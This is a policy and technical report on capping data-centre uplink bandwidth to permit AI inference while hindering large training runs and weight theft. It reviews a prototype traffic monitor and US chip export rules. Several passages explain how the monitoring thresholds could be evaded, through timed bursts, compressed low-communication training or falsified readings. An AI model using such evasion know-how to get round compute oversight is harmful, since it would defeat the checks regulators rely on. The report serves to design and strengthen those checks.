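Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard. It wants to lower them enough that it would detect a theft of model weights before the thief had finished. In its report on the standard, Anthropic calls the limits more unusual and experimental than its other security measures, and describes them as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. The standard doesn't aim to stop the most capable state attackers.

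RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) does address such attackers. It proposes facilities with data diodes, which physically let data through in only one direction. RAND says existing technology is sufficient, but because these facilities restrict connections, software changes and physical access, it recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response. Hardware of this kind would also suit a serving pod with different caps for each direction.

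Preventing theft and preventing training require different caps. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ten-hour transfer might be slow enough to discourage joint training, but weights that a thief can remove in ten hours are not secure. Caps on single pods are also weak against theft, because all the pods hold the same weights and each can leak a different part. At 1 Mb/s each, 128 pods could together send out Llama 3.1 405B in 14 hours, so preventing theft takes a limit on the whole data centre.

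### Costs and objections

The equipment should be cheap. nacicankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's total cost, and that taps on its internal traffic cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. A device that only limits speed is simpler than a tap because it doesn't have to record anything, though each pod needs one. Scher and Thiergart expect development and hardware to cost little and think the approach could be ready in less than two years.

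The operator would lose more flexibility. An operator that moves servers to training at night, as DeepSeek does, would have to throw a switch that inspectors watch, and the pods would then count as training pods.

Random routing could use up even more capacity, because an agent's next call would almost always go to a pod without its cache, which would have to process the whole history again. Lucid Computing counts the repeated history in its traffic estimate but not as a loss of capacity, and says the effect on performance needs more research. For services with many agents, a low outbound cap looks like the better option.

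**Pod size.** A pod has to be large enough to serve models efficiently, but the larger it is, the more it can train alone. Operators of systems as large as Google's groups of 9,600 TPUs would have to divide them into smaller pods and would lose some speed. Scher and Thiergart note that if an agreement were also meant to restrict serving the largest models, it could limit pods to four chips, which would make serving those models slow.

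**Image output.** A 1.4 MB image of 1024 by 1024 pixels would take 11 seconds to leave a pod at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest making most pods text-only and supervising a few others more closely, or letting pods receive images but not send them. A 1 Gb/s link could carry about 90 such images per second, so an agreement could raise the cap for image pods rather than remove it.

Agents search the web and run programs, and a pod that did this itself would need open connections to many other computers. Lucid Computing requires the pod to do only inference. The model writes a request for a tool, and a server outside the pod runs the tool and returns the result as a new prompt. The company expects ordinary text services to need modest re-engineering, but developers who debug, fine-tune or install software inside the pod to need considerably more.

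No uplink cap can prevent someone from training small models inside a single pod. At the speed assumed above, a GB200 rack performs about 4.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, so it would need a little over two years to reach 10^25, the level above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. Lucid Computing leaves training inside one pod to a later stage, in which inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work.

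**Reversibility.** An operator can restore the fast connections as easily as it removed them. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage because a state may be more willing to accept limits it can leave, and the parties can relax the limits if large training runs become safe. Reversibility also means the arrangement could collapse after a change of government, as happened when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. Limits built into the chips would last longer, but a state with years to prepare could make chips without them.

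## What tests and an earlier interconnect rule show

Most of the figures behind the proposed caps are calculations, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on a small cluster in 2026. The United States also used a related limit from October 2022 to November 2023, when it restricted exports of AI chips partly by the speed of their links.

### A prototype on four GPUs

The test cluster consisted of two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with two A100 GPUs each. A 100 Gb/s Ethernet link (12.5 GB/s in each direction) joined the servers. Each server represented a pod, with the Ethernet link as its uplink. The GPUs had no NVLink, so within a server they exchanged data over PCIe, the ordinary connection for expansion cards, at about 32 GB/s. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the proposal for a 1 Mb/s cap, supervised the project.

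A monitoring program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a central database. A second program raised an alert when the readings crossed a threshold. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed procedure, the inspector supplies the monitoring program and suggests a limit, normally 1 to 10 Mb/s. An operator whose services need more can negotiate a higher limit. The operator then installs the program and vouches that it covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered the readings.

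| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training with an exchange at every step | Llama 3.1 8B, and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion weights | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo with 500 local steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s, otherwise almost none |
| Writing text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Up to 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | Wan2.2 | Less than images |

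Averaged over a whole run, training sent about 1 GB/s, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe as roughly 100,000 times the traffic of text inference. The comparison somewhat favors the case for separate limits, because training ran at full speed while the text model received only one request every two seconds. It answered each request with about 500 words, which averages some 330 tokens per second. The text model was also almost nine times as large as the Llama model in the training test, and larger models generate text more slowly.

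A fairer comparison would use the same model and a full load. If the two A100s in a server only read prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, at half their peak speed, they would take in about 19,500 tokens per second, or 41 KB/s at 17 bits per token. Training would send 25,000 to 50,000 times as much, depending on whether one counts the average over the run or the steady rate. This gap is smaller than the published one.

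The DiLoCo test is harder to interpret. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, a factor of roughly 100. Exchanging updates every 500 steps should have cut traffic by a factor of at least 250, even if the updates used four bytes per weight and ordinary training used two, so the two runs probably had different numbers of steps. If the graph shows five-minute averages, as the others do, each burst carried 45 to 60 GB, and the whole DiLoCo run contained only about two exchanges. The alert caught them easily, but two exchanges are little evidence of what traffic a long run would produce or whether the alert would catch an operator who tries to hide it.

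### What the thresholds would catch

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alert at 1 MB/s and another at 2 GB sent within an hour. An operator could evade the first alert by timing short bursts to fall between two readings, and the Ethernet link can carry 2 GB in 0.16 seconds. The second alert covers this weakness.

They also conclude that 1 MB/s would work as a hard limit and keep forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. This is clearly right for ordinary training. The 10 TB in their test take about 83 minutes to send at 2 GB/s and would take almost four months at 1 MB/s. But DiLoCo's 100 GB would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s, about twenty times as long as the ordinary run takes at 2 GB/s. That is well short of the hundredfold increase that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give as an example of a prohibitive slowdown.

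Newer methods would probably stay within both thresholds on this cluster. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update of an 8-billion-weight model is 220 MB. If each server processes 131,072 tokens per step, as each Llama pod did, and its GPUs run at half their peak speed, thirty local steps take about ten minutes. A server that spread each update over the following round would send 0.36 MB/s, or 1.3 GB per hour, and set off neither alert. If it instead paused training during each exchange and sent at the full 1 MB/s, it would lose less than four minutes per round.

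The gap between training and inference is narrowest for small models, so this isn't evidence against limits on pods that could train large models. But it means the prototype's success depended on testing only the plain 2023 version of DiLoCo.

The same thresholds would be too tight for many real services. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would produce 1.4 MB/s of traffic, which is above their limit and comes to 5 GB per hour. Their image server would have sent 2.5 GB and triggered the hourly alert if it had kept up 700 KB/s for an hour. They chose the thresholds partly by looking at the graphs, and describe them as specific to their models and cluster.

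Scaling the limit with the number of chips doesn't solve this. A limit of 1 MB/s for two GPUs would become 36 MB/s for a rack of 72. That is plenty for text, but it would slow a GB200 rack training a model with Covenant-72B's settings only about fivefold.

### What the prototype left out

Each copy of the model in the test fit on one server, so the only traffic between servers was requests, results and the initial loading of the model. No attention caches crossed the link. At 1 MB/s, the 22 GB cache of a typical coding session with Llama 3.1 70B would take six hours to move. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much an operator would lose by keeping all cache transfers inside a pod.

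The tests also don't replace measurements from a commercial service. DeepSeek's published token counts are the closest substitute. They imply that each of its eight-GPU servers took in about 66 KB/s of prompts at 17 bits per token and sent 18 KB/s of answers. Packaged for web delivery, the answers alone would take 2.2 MB/s, which exceeds the prototype's limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that inference at leading developers could generate more network traffic than their tests suggest. They also point out that many chips in a data centre run experiments, which resemble neither a production training run nor a production service.

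The weakest part of the prototype is security, which the project didn't try to solve. The monitoring program runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that even an average developer could make it report false figures. It watches only the main Ethernet card and the PCIe connections, so it would miss traffic on the separate management network that a server usually has. The monitor would prove nothing between rival states, but it might still help an operator reassure its own customers or a friendly regulator, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect it to take only a couple of person-weeks to install.

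### Equipment outside the operator's control

A more trustworthy version would measure or limit traffic with separate equipment on the link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that the engineering company Amodo Design has built such a limiter. It uses DPUs, programmable processors that sit between a computer and the network, to cap the bandwidth of a single server tray.

Amodo Design has also tested the harder task of recording what passes over a link. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes equipment that computes a fingerprint of every packet at 400 Gb/s, so that an inspector can later check whether the operator has declared all the traffic. A link at that speed can carry up to 595 million of the smallest packets per second, which was too many for a server with a 32-core processor. The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, which are more realistic for large transfers, but needed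 nearly all of its processing capacity at 1,500 bytes.

The DPU did worse: its built-in encryption hardware, which can also compute fingerprints, reached only about 162 Gb/s because the data had to pass through the DPU's memory twice and the memory was too slow. Amodo Design concludes that using a whole server for every link is unlikely to be acceptable in a data centre with more than 10,000 links, and that some forms of verification will probably need purpose-built chips.

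These results make a capped uplink look more attractive. Even Lucid Computing's relatively loose cap of 1 Gb/s is 1/400 of the speed in Amodo's tests, and each pod would need only one fingerprinting device, so an inspector could record fingerprints of all the traffic on a capped uplink with modest equipment. Fast fingerprinting would matter mainly when an operator loads a new model at full speed.

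### The 600 GB/s export rule

The American rule instead limited the links of individual chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it expected to refuse most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two thresholds, and the requirement covered only chips that reached both.

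The computing threshold was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The communication threshold was a total of at least 600 GB/s across all inputs and outputs connecting the chip to other chips, excluding memory chips. The A100 only just reached both. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and NVIDIA states 600 GB/s for its links.

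NVIDIA could therefore keep selling a chip with the A100's full computing power if it slowed the links. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from a Washington research institute, the company designed two chips for China to stay below the limit. The A800 was a version of the A100 with 400 GB/s, and the H800 a version of the newer H100. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, put the H800's links at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. (CSIS gives 300 GB/s for the H800.)

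DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Zhao and colleagues explain that they avoided tensor parallelism during training because it would have been inefficient over the H800's slower links. Instead, they split the model across the chips by layers and experts. The slower links still reduced training speed somewhat and required a good deal of extra engineering, but the company was able to train one of the strongest models of its time.

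By the autumn of 2023, the US government had concluded that the rule was too permissive. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. In a summary of the new rule, the bureau announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, citing public comments, recent technical developments and its own analysis of how the old rule had worked.

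From November 2023, a data-centre chip with a score of at least 4,800 needed a licence however slow its links were, so the rule covered the A800. The strictest category also included data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 if they had a high performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this so that buyers couldn't get round the rule by combining many small chips.

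CSIS argues that the link threshold had been too easy to evade, because manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips whose links the buyer could speed up later. The 2022 rule formally prohibited the second method by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden speed. But exporters had to take the speed from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so the criterion depended heavily on what the manufacturer chose to publish. NVIDIA didn't need to understate its speeds, because a chip that really had 400 GB/s links was legal and still good for training.

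The US government has revised the controls several times since 2023. According to CSIS, a 2024 ban on exporting advanced memory chips to China aimed to limit how fast processors can read their data. The controls also came to cover link speed again, but more narrowly. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a later chip designed for that market, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

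The 2023 rule also dealt with connections in its definition of a supercomputer, which is a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). When a company asked whether the type of connection mattered, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of processor cores in one place, connected by a fast network. Computers that work together over the internet across long distances don't count. The computers in a decentralised run like Covenant-72B would therefore fall outside the definition, whatever their combined computing power.

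### Why slower chip links affect both kinds of work

The export rule was meant to keep powerful chips out of Chinese military and surveillance systems, and training large models was one of the main concerns. It wasn't an attempt to permit inference while preventing training, but it shows what would happen if someone tried to separate the two by limiting each chip's links.

Inside the Llama pods of 128 GPUs, each chip sends an average of 38 GB/s for tensor parallelism in training and 36 GB/s in prefill. The H100's links can carry 450 GB/s in one direction, and the H800's about 200 GB/s. If the chips wait for every transfer and the links run at full speed, replacing H100s with H800s would lengthen training by about 11 per cent, prefill by about 10 per cent and decoding by only about 2 per cent.

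The traffic that distinguishes training is much too small for such a limit to affect. Each chip in the Llama run needed to send only about 1 GB/s of gradients to other copies of the model. A threshold of 600 GB/s in total, or 300 GB/s each way, is some 300 times higher. A per-chip limit would have to be below 1 GB/s to obstruct that exchange, but the chips could then no longer share a copy of a large model efficiently, a problem that an uplink cap avoids.

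Limits on chips can affect prefill and decoding differently, though. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for chip designs that comply with the American limits on computing power, bandwidth and performance density. Compared with an existing restricted chip, their best designs improved prefill by only 4 per cent but decoding by 27 per cent. This is probably because the rules directly restrict computing power, which prefill and training need most, while designers can speed up decoding with faster memory. Such rules would therefore tend to hold back both training and prefill.

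The A800 also shows that a chip can escape a threshold rule entirely with a modest reduction in performance, since NVIDIA avoided the licence requirement by cutting the A100's link speed by a third. A cap on traffic doesn't have this weakness. A pod kept just below an uplink cap of 1 Mb/s still has only about a millionth of the bandwidth that ordinary data-parallel training of Llama 3.1 405B needs. Inspectors could also measure the uplink's speed themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's brochure.

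DeepSeek's experience is less encouraging for a cap, because within about two years its engineers redesigned their training around the one resource that the rule made scarce. A cap on uplinks would give many more engineers a reason to improve low-communication training. Anyone setting such a cap should therefore leave a margin for improvements made after the agreement begins.
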